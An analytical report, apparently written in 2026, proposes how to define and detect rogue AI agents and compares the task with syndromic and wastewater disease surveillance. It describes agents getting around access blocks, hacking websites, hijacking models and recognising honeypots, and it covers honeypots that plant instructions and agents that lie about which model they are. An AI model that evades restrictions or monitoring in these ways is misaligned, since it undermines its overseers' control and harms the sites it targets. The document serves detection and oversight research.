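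| Suspected | Software appears to choose its own steps towards a goal, and it gets round an access limit or uses a service in a way the owner does not allow | Meets the suspected definition of a rogue agent, and appears to obtain its own computing power or to survive a shutdown by its developer |
| Probable | Also has a link to a confirmed case or to a particular developer or operator, and there is evidence that it broke a restriction placed on it | Meets the probable definition of a rogue agent, runs on computers that neither its developer nor its operator controls, and appears to pay for or seize them itself |
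| Confirmed | Run records, or an acknowledgement by the developer or operator, identify the agent and show that nobody authorised the action | Meets the confirmed definition of a rogue agent; investigators also recover a working copy from such a computer, trace how it gets its resources, and find no person keeping it running |

The **autonomy** criterion requires signs that software, rather than a person, chose each step. For a suspected case, this can be a matter of judgement, which technical tests can later strengthen.

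**Lack of authorisation** applies to specific actions, not to access in general. OpenAI had authorised the wiki agents to read the web but had blocked them from writing to it. Fortune distinguished them from the Hugging Face attackers because OpenAI had authorised their web use, which was true only of reading. An unauthorised action also doesn't have to be a hack. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) described the agents' behaviour on more than ten other sites as closer in some respects to spam, though still unauthorised.

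**Independence from the developer's computers** is necessary for a self-sustaining agent but proves little alone, since ordinary customers run downloaded models on their own machines. It is harder to rule out a hidden operator who pays the bills. A shutdown can help test whether agents depend on the developer. Agent traffic on DseWiki and urlquery.net collapsed on the same day, probably because OpenAI intervened, which is strong evidence that those agents depended on the company. Similar traffic continued on urlquery.net into September, but a developer starting new runs is a simpler explanation than agents surviving the shutdown.

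The tiers would let people respond in proportion to the evidence. After a suspected case, a website's owner could preserve the logs and contact the likely developer. A probable case would justify blocking the traffic and warning other sites. None of these steps requires proof. The tiers would not determine whether there is a legal duty to report a case.

### Three cases under the definition

The urlquery.net investigators already grade their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. Cable and colleagues describe the evidence from November 2025 as weaker. It consists of bursts of requests for old theme park statistics and Thai government data, using different web addresses, and a person with a simple script could have produced them. The investigators also acknowledge that agents may have been using the service only to look things up, which their developer might have permitted. These requests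 are suspected cases at most. Their targets match those of later agent activity, but a shared interest in public statistics is weak evidence that they are connected.

The traffic of 6 March 2026 is stronger on every criterion. The agent moved to more elaborate methods as each simpler one failed, which suggests autonomy and an effort to get around a limit. From mid-April, the most elaborate of these methods appeared in thousands of requests, many aimed at the wiki swarm's targets. The March activity would therefore be a probable case, although only those later requests connect it to the wiki.

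Counting the November requests would also lengthen the delay before discovery, from at most 201 days to about ten months.

DseWiki would have moved through all three tiers. Its moderator saw spam in June, and a published definition might have prompted a closer look at posts in which the visitors traded answers to timed questions. By 4 September there was enough evidence for a probable case. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can use a company's name, so the visits from OpenAI-related addresses just before the activity stopped are better evidence. The posts also contained ways around restrictions, which implies that the agents had been restricted.

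An OpenAI spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents were the company's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed the incident and called it misalignment, meaning that the AI had failed to follow human intentions. Its statement covers both whose agents they were and their lack of authorisation, so the case would be reclassified as confirmed.

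Confirming one case can also strengthen the evidence for related cases. Cable and colleagues directly link two of the three hacking attempts on urlquery.net to the swarm on DseWiki. Those two targeted the website Data USA and the Australian health agency. The third, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, would remain suspected because the paper does not directly link it to the swarm.

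### Who knows what was authorised?

A critic could object that outsiders can never apply the definition because only the developer knows what it authorised. Higgins (2026) goes further, arguing in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that OpenAI's agents did things that were unexpected but not restricted. He cites a statement in which Sam Altman announced a review of agents' internet use and mentioned no guardrails, but this is weak evidence because the statement did not describe what OpenAI had blocked. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports the block on writing, and Redwood Research writes that OpenAI intended to isolate the agents in the Hugging Face case from one another.

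Higgins's argument does reveal a loophole. If a case requires a broken rule, a developer that sets no rules can never have a rogue agent. The loophole could be closed by treating certain acts, such as breaking into a stranger's computer, as unauthorised unless the developer or operator shows that it permitted them. Requiring explicit permission for every step would be too strict, since agents are useful partly because they choose steps that nobody listed.

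Users also sometimes have information that the developer lacks. According to CybersecAsia, Bill Simpson-Young, who is associated with an Australian AI research organisation, said that a person can make a harmless request and the AI can then do something separate that nobody explicitly authorised. In that case, the user can say what they asked for.

The objection is strongest for confirmed cases. The wiki investigators could not see the agents' internal reasoning and did not know whether the task was part of training or testing. Outsiders did see transcripts from the Hugging Face case, but David Krueger told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Transcripts may also become less informative, as OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A definition based on permissions rather than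 motives would be less affected by these problems, because the instructions and access settings would still be on file.

A company could keep its cases out of the confirmed total by refusing to answer questions, which would make its agents appear better behaved than those of more forthcoming companies. Publishing probable cases alongside confirmed ones would reduce this advantage.

Hubei had a similar problem when it ran short of tests. As a partial remedy, Tsang and colleagues suggest testing some of the clinically diagnosed patients and using the results to correct the total. An independent examiner could do the same with probable agent cases. To use invented numbers, if there were 200 probable cases and the examiner confirmed 40 of a random 50 from the developers' records, the best estimate would be about 160 true cases. The correction would be reliable only if the examiner chose the sample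 and the developers opened their records for every case in it.

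## Telling AI agents apart from human-operated bots

When a developer does not share its records, investigators must judge from external evidence whether a visitor was an AI agent. They face four separate questions: whether the traffic is automated, whether a language model is choosing the steps, whether a human is directing it, and who runs it. A script that copies web pages on a timer is automated but contains no model. A criminal's agent may use a model to choose every step while a person sets its goal.

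| Question | Useful evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the traffic automated? | Speed, connection settings, mouse movement | Whether the software is an agent or an ordinary script |
| Is a language model choosing the steps? | New methods after a failure, replies to planted text, writing style | Whether a person is passing on a model's suggestions |
| Is a human directing it? | Captured instructions, the operator's records | How closely the person supervised each step |
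| Who runs it? | Network addresses, names of internal machines, shared keys | Whether an address belongs to the operator, a cloud company or a victim |

### Automated traffic

Automation is the easiest of the four to establish. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that recorded how each visitor set up its encrypted connection, what its browser reported about itself, when it sent requests and how it moved the mouse. The visitors were people, six kinds of web agent and three conventional crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically. Using all of these signals, a simple classifier identified every type of visitor with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, however, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was just over 60%. The perfect score also comes from one website with a known set of visitors, so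 the false positive rate on ordinary traffic could be much higher.

Response speed can help distinguish machines from people, but not AI agents from scripts. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, found that their test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, but so did most of the conventional bots that attacked their decoy server. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes a much faster attacker recorded by an Amazon decoy in 2026. It chose a tool offering cloud credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions, then performed 94 actions without a syntax error. No person types that fast, but a script that searched the descriptions for the word "credentials" could have chosen just as quickly. The attacker's sensible use of tools that Amazon had invented for the decoy is better evidence of a model.

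### Signs of a language model

Fetterman lists traces of the OpenAI swarm that may also appear in criminals' attack tools. They include bursts of activity, separated by pauses while the model chooses its next step, and the agents' habit of labelling their own work. The pattern of bursts and pauses comes from activity that investigators had already attributed to agents, so its false positive rate is unknown. Ordinary software that waits on a slow database would also pause between bursts.

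Adaptation after failure is better evidence. The agents on Tencent's cloud tried one workaround after another when Amap, the Chinese map service, blocked them, including asking other online services to fetch the pages. A programmer can give a script a list of fallbacks, but only for obstacles the programmer foresaw.

Writing style can help too, although it is easy to disguise. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested classifiers that separate bots from people on social media, using a score where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced measurements of the text with values typical of human writing, the text classifier's score fell from 0.842 to 0.466. A classifier based on account behaviour stayed at 0.981, but the researchers did not alter the behaviour data, and bots that also imitated people's habits might have lowered that score.

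Sometimes clicks and timing are enough to identify the model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on shopping and research tasks, and their classifier identified the models with F1 scores of up to 96%. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers trained the classifier on one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and tested it on another. Most results were only modestly better than guessing at detecting models that were new to the classifier. The researchers assumed throughout that the website had already identified its visitor as an agent.

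### Honeypots built to catch agents

Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to count AI agents among real attackers. They planted instructions in their decoy server's welcome message, files and command outputs. Conventional attack software ignores these instructions. A person can follow them but needs several seconds to read and type, whereas a language model can follow them almost at once. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as a potential agent if it followed the instructions and as a confirmed one if it also replied quickly.

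In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or roughly one in a million. One visitor that obeyed the text often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was more likely a person who happened to comply. The count of eight could also be too low, because the test could not detect agents that ignored the planted text. Nobody knows which attempts came from agents, so the decoy's sensitivity cannot be calculated.

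Newer models recognise this kind of planted text as a trick. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set agents running five models to attack a decoy server whose planted text asked them to report which model they were. None of the 30 runs produced a true name. In the 21 runs that the researchers could assess for suspicion, every agent recognised the text as attempted manipulation, and 12 called the server a trap because of it. Agents still posted something to the address in the text 27 times. Planted text can therefore reveal that a model is present even when it doesn't reveal which one, but it can also alert the attacker.

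Pasquini and colleagues propose instead requiring attackers to give identifying information before they can get something they want. One decoy asks visitors to name their model to connect, and then to write notes justifying a change before it releases credentials. These requests look like routine office procedure. In a direct comparison with the planted text, the decoy obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs.

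Agents identified themselves less reliably in a larger test with 15 models. They gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually that of a retired model, and on one decoy 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same old version of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers used the first plausible name an agent gave, or its writing style if it gave none. This method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys, compared with 36% to 54% for writing style alone. A separate decoy identified the harness in 92% of runs, partly by keeping a request waiting to see when the harness timed out.

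An attacker who knows about the method can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers did this with six models, agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the model in 77% of runs. Overall accuracy rose to 79% when the researchers trusted a declared name only if they had samples of that model's writing. However, every false name in the test belonged to a model they had no samples of, so an attacker could get past this rule by choosing the name of a model that had been sampled.

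Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so they did not measure how often the decoys would mistake something else for one. The classifier would match a person's prose to whichever model came closest. Decoys also miss agents that avoid them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent called Rouxii that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the signs of a honeypot, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

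### The Tencent-hosted fleet

The agents that queried Amap left evidence on all four questions. The volume of scans made the automation obvious. In their preliminary report on the case, *We found a Chinese agent fleet*, Perez, Elasky and colleagues (2026) counted 1,810 scans covering 213 places on 4 October alone, with up to 14 runs active at once.

The agents sent their results to online drop boxes, and the investigators found that 14 of the 15 they could read came from Tencent Cloud addresses. This suggested where the agents were hosted, but on its own it was weak evidence of who operated them, since anyone can rent a server from a cloud company. The data also reached the drop boxes through a machine with a more specific name, "hysandbox-ats". Hy is short for Hunyuan, Tencent's AI unit, and a sandbox is a closed environment for running agents. Labels that the agents wrote late in the day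 by universal time also carried the next day's date, as they would in China. Perez and colleagues concluded that the fleet probably came from Tencent Hy.

The agents put the word "claude" in 211 scans. Perez and colleagues judged this label to be a mistake because the agents' code matched that of two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 and Zhipu's GLM, and did not match Claude's. Such a mistake is plausible, since models also gave false names in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, possibly because they had picked up old names from their training data or from training on another model's output. But the code match also calls for caution, because attributions based on writing style alone were wrong about half the time or more in the same experiments, and code may be no easier to attribute than prose.

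Tencent confirmed part of the attribution on 16 October. The company acknowledged that it had been using the agents to evaluate third-party models and denied that the activity came from Hunyuan models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). The investigators had therefore identified the host correctly, but a company can run anyone's model in its sandbox. If Tencent's denial is accurate, it rules out Hy4 and leaves GLM as the better match. Claude is also a third-party model, so the denial does not rule it out, and the case against the "claude" label still depends on the comparison of code.

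Eicher and colleagues also exchanged messages with the fleet while it was running. They added text hidden from human readers to the preliminary report. The text offered agents a service for fetching web data, and the researchers answered the requests themselves with the help of a Claude agent. One agent replied about seven minutes after each of two messages. It called itself an automated research agent checking a fact about a map for its operator, and later wrote that it was running in "Tencent hysandbox". It did not answer when asked which model it was, and it declined to give technical details of its environment, citing security.

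A relevant reply to an unexpected question is good evidence that a language model wrote it, although a person could also have typed one in seven minutes. The exchange is weaker evidence of the host, because the investigators had hidden their offer in a report that already named both Tencent and the sandbox, and an agent that found the offer could have copied the name from the same page. Tencent's acknowledgement is much stronger evidence of the host.

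Contact also changed the activity the investigators were trying to observe. After they checked map data for the agent, it reported that its task was complete. Other people could interfere too. Perez and colleagues recorded a third party using one of the drop boxes to leave a note telling the operator to change its infrastructure, so a message found there might not have come from an agent.

### Agents that criminals direct

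The fleet on Tencent's cloud mostly looked for information on which entrances people use at parks and zoos. Agents that do exactly what their criminal operators want can do far more damage.

Investigators could establish that people directed Skynet, the agent that hijacked AI models to mine cryptocurrency, because they had its instructions. An agent that uses someone else's model has to send that model its instructions, and Symantec's decoy was posing as an unprotected AI service. Poireault reports that the decoy captured all of Skynet's instructions in the summer of 2026. The instructions described about 74 tools and presented credential theft as legitimate development work. Skynet needed no approval for individual actions, but the instructions are strong evidence that people chose its goals. Finding those people is harder, because sending the work through a stranger's model helps to hide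 them. A decoy of this kind would also miss an agent that ran on its own copy of a model.

Some attacks mix human and machine work. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, a November 2026 report from Symantec, describes intruders who at first typed commands by hand and made errors, while security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. The next day they submitted long, error-free scripts for almost two hours, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. A model probably wrote those scripts, but the traces do not show whether a person or an agent submitted them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes human attackers who manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions with minimal oversight. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked further campaigns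 in which attackers deployed autonomous agents with standard hacking tools.

Harmful behaviour is therefore a poor test of autonomy. Even actions that look like self-preservation may have been ordered. One of the seven tasks Pasquini and colleagues gave their agents was to leave a way back into the target that would survive a password change. An agent that did this against its instructions could leave the same traces on the victim's machine, so investigators would need to see the instructions to tell the two cases apart.

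Traces on servers may link them to one another without identifying who runs them. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes 13 servers in Hong Kong, three of which had the same identifying keys and default certificate. The security firm Hunt.io judged with moderate confidence, based on another overlap between servers, that the same group was running two systems for controlling hacked machines.

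### Signed identities

Websites could avoid some of this work if agents identified themselves, but existing methods depend on honesty. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, and visitors name their software in a line of each request. Kang and colleagues cite research showing that AI bots widely disregard robots.txt. They also cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that the AI search company Perplexity had disguised its crawler as an ordinary user's browser.

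A signed identity is harder to fake. Under proposals such as Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes a public key and signs its agents' requests with the matching secret key. A website can then check which operator signed a request. A registration scheme could add a central list of approved operators.

Signatures would be most useful when a registered agent misbehaves. If the visitors to DseWiki had carried OpenAI's signature, the wiki's moderator would have known in June whom to contact. A missing signature is much less informative, because people's browsers, old scripts and criminals' agents would all arrive without one. A self-sustaining agent would also lack one, since it would have no operator to vouch for it. Nor would signatures identify agents that work through other services. When the fleet used urlquery.net to open Amap's pages, any signature Amap received would have been the scanning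 service's.

Software can check a signature with almost no errors, but nobody knows what share of rogue agents would carry one, so signature schemes have no meaningful sensitivity figure. A website could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but it would first have to work out which unsigned visitors were automated, using the same evidence from connections, timing and mouse movements that it needs today.

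## Syndromic and wastewater surveillance

Public health agencies can often spot an outbreak without first examining individual patients. They look for an unusual rise in symptoms across a region, or for a virus in a town's sewage, and then search for the people affected. Data that internet companies already collect might give a similar early warning of rogue AI, which would be useful because judging AI agents one visitor at a time is slow and uncertain.

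### Symptoms before diagnoses

Syndromic surveillance tracks symptoms and provisional diagnoses instead of confirmed diseases. In the United States, hospitals, health departments and CDC do this through the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). CDC's *About NSSP* describes the route that the data take from the hospital to the analysts. The whole process has five steps:

1. A patient arrives at an emergency department, and staff record the main complaint, such as "fever and cough".
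2. The hospital removes identifying details and sends the complaint, diagnosis codes, patient characteristics and location to a health department or a regional data exchange.
3. The record reaches a shared national platform, often within 24 hours of the visit.
4. Software groups visits into syndromes, such as influenza-like illness, and compares each group with the level that analysts expect for that place and season.
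5. An epidemiologist reviews any unusual rise and contacts local officials, who can look for the cause.

Analysts often track the share of visits due to an illness, because the total number of patients changes for many reasons. Suppose influenza-like illness normally accounts for 40 of every 1,000 October visits in a hypothetical county. If it rises to 70 of every 1,000, something may be spreading. A rise in the count alone could just mean that a neighbouring hospital had closed and its patients had gone elsewhere.

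More than 7,500 health care facilities, including 85% of US emergency departments, contribute data, and the platform receives over 10.2 million messages a day. The system can be this large because it uses information hospitals already record for treatment and billing, so nobody has to suspect an outbreak or fill in an extra form.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how CDC looked for H5N1 bird flu in people by checking syndromic data for unusual influenza activity in areas with infected cattle herds. When CDC saw a rise, it asked state or local authorities whether H5N1 was the cause. Focusing on these areas should improve the positive predictive value, since a flu-like illness is more likely to be bird flu near an infected herd. But the US had only 71 confirmed human cases between April 2024 and March 2026, so most rises would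 still have had another cause.

After a power failure in August 2003, New York City's syndromic system detected a rise in diarrhoea that the city's other surveillance had missed. Investigators linked the illness to meat and seafood, which had probably spoiled. But in April 2009 the city learned of its first cluster of a new H1N1 influenza from a school nurse, who reported about 100 ill students. A cluster of that size is easy to miss in a large city's emergency data, especially if most patients are mildly ill and stay at home.

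Officials and experts told GAO that surveillance still relies on "astute clinicians" who call the health department when they notice something odd, and that these calls can come sooner than syndromic data. Syndromic data also omit people who feel well or avoid hospitals. In 2024, measles spread in Oregon through a close-knit community that did not readily seek health care.

### From sewage to a trend

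Wastewater surveillance can detect infections in people who never see a doctor. Infected people shed pieces of virus when they use the toilet, shower or wash their hands, even if they have no symptoms. Sewers carry this material to a treatment plant, where one sample can represent a whole town.

*Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US network collects and tests its samples. Most samples are untreated sewage entering a plant. In 2023 and 2024, more than 80% were composites, which combine small amounts collected over time by workers or machines. A composite is less likely than a single scoop to miss a virus that passes through in a short burst. A typical site reported two samples a week.

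Laboratories measure the virus with PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. In 2024, 86% of samples went through digital PCR, which divides the material into thousands of tiny compartments and counts how many contain the target. Some compartments hold more than one copy, so the laboratory corrects the count:

average copies per compartment = −ln(1 − share of positive compartments)

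Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 compartments test positive. The average is then −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 copies per compartment, for a total of about 2,107 copies.

The concentration also depends on how much water is in the sewer, so laboratories normalise it by comparing it with something that people excrete all the time. Pepper mild mottle virus infects pepper plants and passes through people who eat them, which makes it a rough measure of how much human waste a sample contains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that heavy rain cuts the concentration of influenza virus from 1,000 to 500 copies per litre. If the pepper virus also falls by half, their ratio is unchanged and the apparent decline is only dilution. Laboratories used the pepper virus as a control for about 65% of samples in 2023 and 2024, but about 30% had no such control. Many laboratories also add a cattle virus to each sample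 to check how well their processing recovers viral material.

CDC converts the results into a viral activity level so that it can combine sites and compare them over time. For COVID-19, CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) classifies levels up to 2.6 as very low and levels above 11.6 as very high. State and national figures are medians across treatment plants, so one extreme reading has little effect. A median would miss a rare disease, because most plants would detect nothing. For mpox and H5 bird flu, CDC instead reports whether each site has detected the virus.

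In 2023 and 2024, results reached CDC's database a median of seven days after sample collection, down from 14 days in 2022. Testing took two or three days, and laboratories uploaded the results about four days later. Faster uploading could therefore save more time than faster testing.

### How much warning sewage gives

Measles is a useful test of early warning because officials investigate every case, which gives researchers a date to compare with the first positive sample. CDC's *Optimizing Measles Wastewater Detections for Public Health Response* examined stored sewage from the 2024 Oregon outbreak, in which officials found 30 cases. Researchers tried four thresholds for counting a result as a warning. The more sensitive thresholds gave 4 to 10 weeks' notice before doctors found the first case. The stricter ones gave no notice or produced a signal a week after that case was found.

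Researchers found the 10-week lead by testing samples after the outbreak, so it gave officials no warning at the time. Officials using the same threshold in real time would also have to act in places where no outbreak followed. Real-time monitoring in Mesa County, Colorado, gave a shorter lead in August 2025, when sewage tested positive about a week before doctors confirmed two measles cases. Neither patient knew of any exposure. Health officials then traced 225 contacts and found five more cases. Local officials would lose a week's lead if they had to wait seven days for results to reach the national database, so the laboratory needs to alert them directly.

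Sewage testing can sometimes detect a single infected person. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) describes two unrelated travellers with measles in Wisconsin in February 2026. The state's test found virus from one traveller before health authorities identified the case. It missed the other, although two alternative tests confirmed that the virus was in the sewage.

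The patients had different genetic types of measles, and the test could not detect a variant of the second patient's type that was circulating internationally. The test was among the most widely used measles tests in the country, so many other laboratories could not detect the variant either. Its developers released a modified version with an extra probe, the part of the test that recognises the virus. Without the second patient's diagnosis, officials would have had no reason to doubt the negative result.

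A positive result can also be hard to interpret. Oregon officials found measles in a wastewater sample collected in Marion County on 6 October 2025 and alerted doctors on 17 October. According to the State of Oregon's *Measles detected in wastewater in Marion County* (2025), the result meant that at least one infected person had been in the area. Officials did not know whether there was a continuing risk, because that person might have been passing through and the state had no recent reported cases.

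Polio is especially well suited to this method because most infected people have no symptoms and fewer than 1% become paralysed. In summer 2022, doctors in New York State diagnosed polio in an unvaccinated adult with paralysis. Laboratories then tested sewage that had been stored for COVID-19 monitoring and found poliovirus in a sample collected 25 days before the patient's symptoms began. As in Oregon, stored samples let investigators look for a disease that nobody was testing for when the samples were taken.

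### Sequencing for unknown pathogens

PCR detects only the targets its designers chose. Sequencing, which reads the genetic material itself, can reveal more. About half the sites in the US network submitted sequencing data for the COVID-19 virus in 2023 and 2024, according to Mark-Carew and colleagues. Sequencing produced some of the first US detections of Omicron in 2021 and revealed a later variant, BA.2.86, in several states within weeks of its discovery in August 2023. But in both cases, investigators were looking for versions of a virus they already knew.

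Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software matches the fragments against databases of known organisms, and analysts can study any that don't match. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed spending up to $100 million a year on a national system of this kind. It suggests $44 million for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, $10 million for aircraft sewage at six airports, and $26 million for respiratory samples that have tested negative for known pathogens.

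IFP estimates that the swabs would detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, or about one in 6,700. The figure for aircraft sewage is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. These estimates come from simulations, so they are not comparable with Wisconsin's detection of an actual case. The pathogen also makes up less of a sewage sample, so laboratories must sequence many more fragments to find it.

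A metagenomic system would not have depended on the faulty measles probe in Wisconsin, but it might have needed more than one infected person to produce a signal. PCR is better at finding small amounts of a known virus, while metagenomic sequencing is better when nobody knows what to look for. Sequencing also leaves much more for people to review. In IFP's imagined system, software reduces billions of fragments a day to a few hundred unusual ones, and AI tools examine those before any reach a human reviewer.

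### Coverage and funding in the United States

The National Wastewater Surveillance System grew from 295 sites in 2020 to more than 1,800 in 2024, when it covered about 45% of the US population. GAO put the number of sites reporting each week at about 1,500 in July 2026. Coverage is skewed toward metropolitan counties, which made up about 60% of the counties in the network in 2023 and 2024 but 39% of all US counties. The system also misses homes without a sewer connection.

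The network can add new targets quickly. It tested for H5 bird flu at 25 sites in 2023 and 551 in 2024, after the virus spread among dairy cattle. During the 2025 measles outbreaks, laboratories tested more than 27,000 samples. CDC's *National Wastewater Surveillance of Wild-Type Measles Virus to Support Measles Outbreak Response* found that 25 jurisdictions, or 43%, started testing before they had a confirmed case.

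Its funding is much less secure. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned in April 2026 that the system had always depended on supplemental funds and that CDC would have no money to sustain it after 30 September. CDC had by then invested more than $500 million in state health agencies' wastewater programmes. The Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026) describes a proposal to cut annual funding from $125 million to $25 million. ASM coordinated a letter asking Congress for at least $120 million in 2027, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

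Testing continued past the deadline. CDC awarded Verily Health a new contract on 28 September but warned of a brief gap in data from about 200 sites. The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026) reports that, days after the country lost its measles elimination status, members of both parties backed a bill to strengthen wastewater monitoring. But the 2027 budget was still unsettled on 1 December, when Ladyzhets (2026) wrote in *Congress’ latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME* that negotiations would probably continue into January.

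### Internet records that could play the same roles

Syndromic surveillance is practical because hospitals already keep the records it needs. Sewage is useful because nearly everyone in a town contributes to it without taking a test or agreeing to take part. Internet companies also keep records for their own purposes, and some services handle traffic from huge numbers of users. The table shows how six kinds of record might reveal rogue agents.

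| Record | Who holds it | What an agent might leave | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse complaints | Hosting companies, internet providers and website owners | Reports of spam, scanning or attempted break-ins | Activity that nobody notices or reports |
| Cloud billing anomalies | Cloud companies and their customers | Sudden charges or unusual new accounts | Agents on their developer's computers, or with normal-looking bills |
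| Domain-name lookups | Internet providers and lookup services | Names of the sites an agent tried to reach | What it did there, and connections that need no lookup |
| Package registries | The organisations that run them | Bursts of uploads, odd names and the uploaded code | Agents that upload nothing |
| Calls to model services | AI companies and others that host models | The agent's instructions and the model's replies | Agents that run their own copy of a model |
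| Link-scanning services | The service's operator and, for public scans, anyone | Addresses an agent tried to open, and the results | Private scans, and agents that open pages directly |

**Abuse complaints** most resemble the complaints of emergency patients. People describe a symptom, such as a flood of strange edits, without knowing the cause. A hosting company could group complaints by type and look for an unexpected rise. DseWiki's moderator saw such a symptom. A second complaint about similar edits elsewhere might have drawn attention to the pattern, but only if both had reached the same company. Agents that work through another service are a further problem, because the victim would complain about that service.

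**Cloud billing** data is most useful for finding self-sustaining agents. If an agent hijacked a business's account, the business might notice a bill several times its usual size. Most such bills would have other causes, such as a customer's programming mistake or an ordinary criminal mining cryptocurrency. Billing data would also have been a poor way to detect the OpenAI agents of 2026, since they ran on computing power the company had authorised.

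**Domain-name lookups** come closest to sewage in how much of a population they cover. Before a computer connects to a named website, it usually asks a lookup service for the site's numerical address. A provider could therefore count how many of its customers' machines contact a particular drop box or model service. But authorised agents and ordinary programs look up many of the same names as rogue agents. A laboratory can recognise a virus in sewage by its genetic sequences, but a lookup for a popular website contains nothing specific to a rogue agent.

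**Package registries** have already provided useful evidence, as in the RubyGems attack. An agent that only downloaded packages would have left much less evidence, because downloads are so common that a registry would struggle to pick out one agent's requests.

**Calls to model services** contain the richest evidence. A model provider sees the instructions that customers give their agents, just as Symantec saw Skynet's through its decoy, and can look for signs that an agent is exceeding them. But an agent that had copied its weights to another machine would no longer need the provider, so this source could stop providing evidence just when the agent became self-sustaining.

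The link-scanning service urlquery.net is the best-documented case of a shared service recording probable agent activity. Its operator stored the scans for ordinary security checks, much as hospitals record symptoms to treat patients.

The stored scans let investigators look back ten months, as laboratories had done with old sewage samples. Cable and colleagues needed these dated records to see that the activity had progressed from simple requests in November 2025 to hacking attempts in May and June 2026. They suggest that agents may have learned to get around restrictions during one or more training runs. They stress that the evidence does not prove this, and a change in the agents' tasks could have produced the same sequence.

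The scans are a much worse basis for counting agents. Nobody knows what share of rogue agents used urlquery.net, and agents that switched to private channels would disappear from its public records. There is also no equivalent of the pepper virus, so a rise in suspicious scans could just mean that developers were running more agents.

This weakness matters less if the aim is only to detect a threat. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Understanding the Introduction of Pathogens into Humans* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that a system for detecting new threats need not represent the whole population. It can take extra samples where a threat is most likely to appear, whereas measuring how common a disease is requires a representative sample. Link scanners and decoys could therefore be good places to find rogue agents, even though their totals would not show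 whether the number of rogue agents was growing.

Searching these records for a known swarm's phrases has the same weakness as the PCR test for measles that failed in Wisconsin, because both can miss unfamiliar types. Looking for any unusual automated behaviour would be closer to metagenomic sequencing, but it would produce many more harmless oddities to check. A company could run narrow searches every day and keep its full records long enough to search them again when someone discovered a new kind of agent.

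### Pooled sewage and personal logs

Keeping full records is much easier to justify for sewage than for internet traffic. A sample from a treatment plant mixes waste from so many people that a positive result does not identify the infected person. This protects privacy, but it also meant Oregon could only ask doctors to remain alert. Metagenomic sequencing weakens that protection because samples may contain human genetic material, so IFP wants federal guidance on removing that material before anyone publishes the data.

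Syndromic data are more personal than wastewater data, since each record describes one visit. Hospitals remove identifying details before sending the records, although an unusual complaint and a patient's age might still point to someone in a small town. Even so, national analysts can see that visits are rising without learning who the patients are, and local officials can follow up when there is a reason to.

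Network logs often identify people directly. A lookup record can connect a household's internet address to the medical or political websites someone there visits. Calls to a model may contain private conversations, and full web addresses can include passwords or access keys, like the one that appeared on Vanderbilt University's public statistics page. Almost everyone in a large log would have nothing to do with rogue agents, and most would not know anyone was searching it.

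A federated system could reduce the exposure. GAO explains that each organisation in such a system stores and controls its own data while letting others use them for comparisons and analysis. Experts who advised GAO thought this could address local governments' privacy concerns. They also suggested that dairy farmers, who may fear losing sales if they report sick animals, might share more if the reports were anonymous or combined with other farms' data. Cloud companies could similarly fear publicity.

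In a similar system for agents, each cloud company might search its own logs once a week for activity that met an agreed definition of a suspected case. It would send a central analyst only the number of matching accounts and the number of accounts searched. If the share of matching accounts rose, the analyst would ask the company to investigate, as CDC asked local officials about possible bird flu. The company would examine individual customers' records only at that stage.

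An agent with accounts at three cloud companies would appear in the totals three times, and the analyst could not spot the duplication without some way to link the accounts. Companies could compare scrambled versions of account details, but this would fail if the agent gave each company different details. A shared IP address would be stronger evidence of a link, but it might identify an innocent customer whose computer the agent had hijacked.

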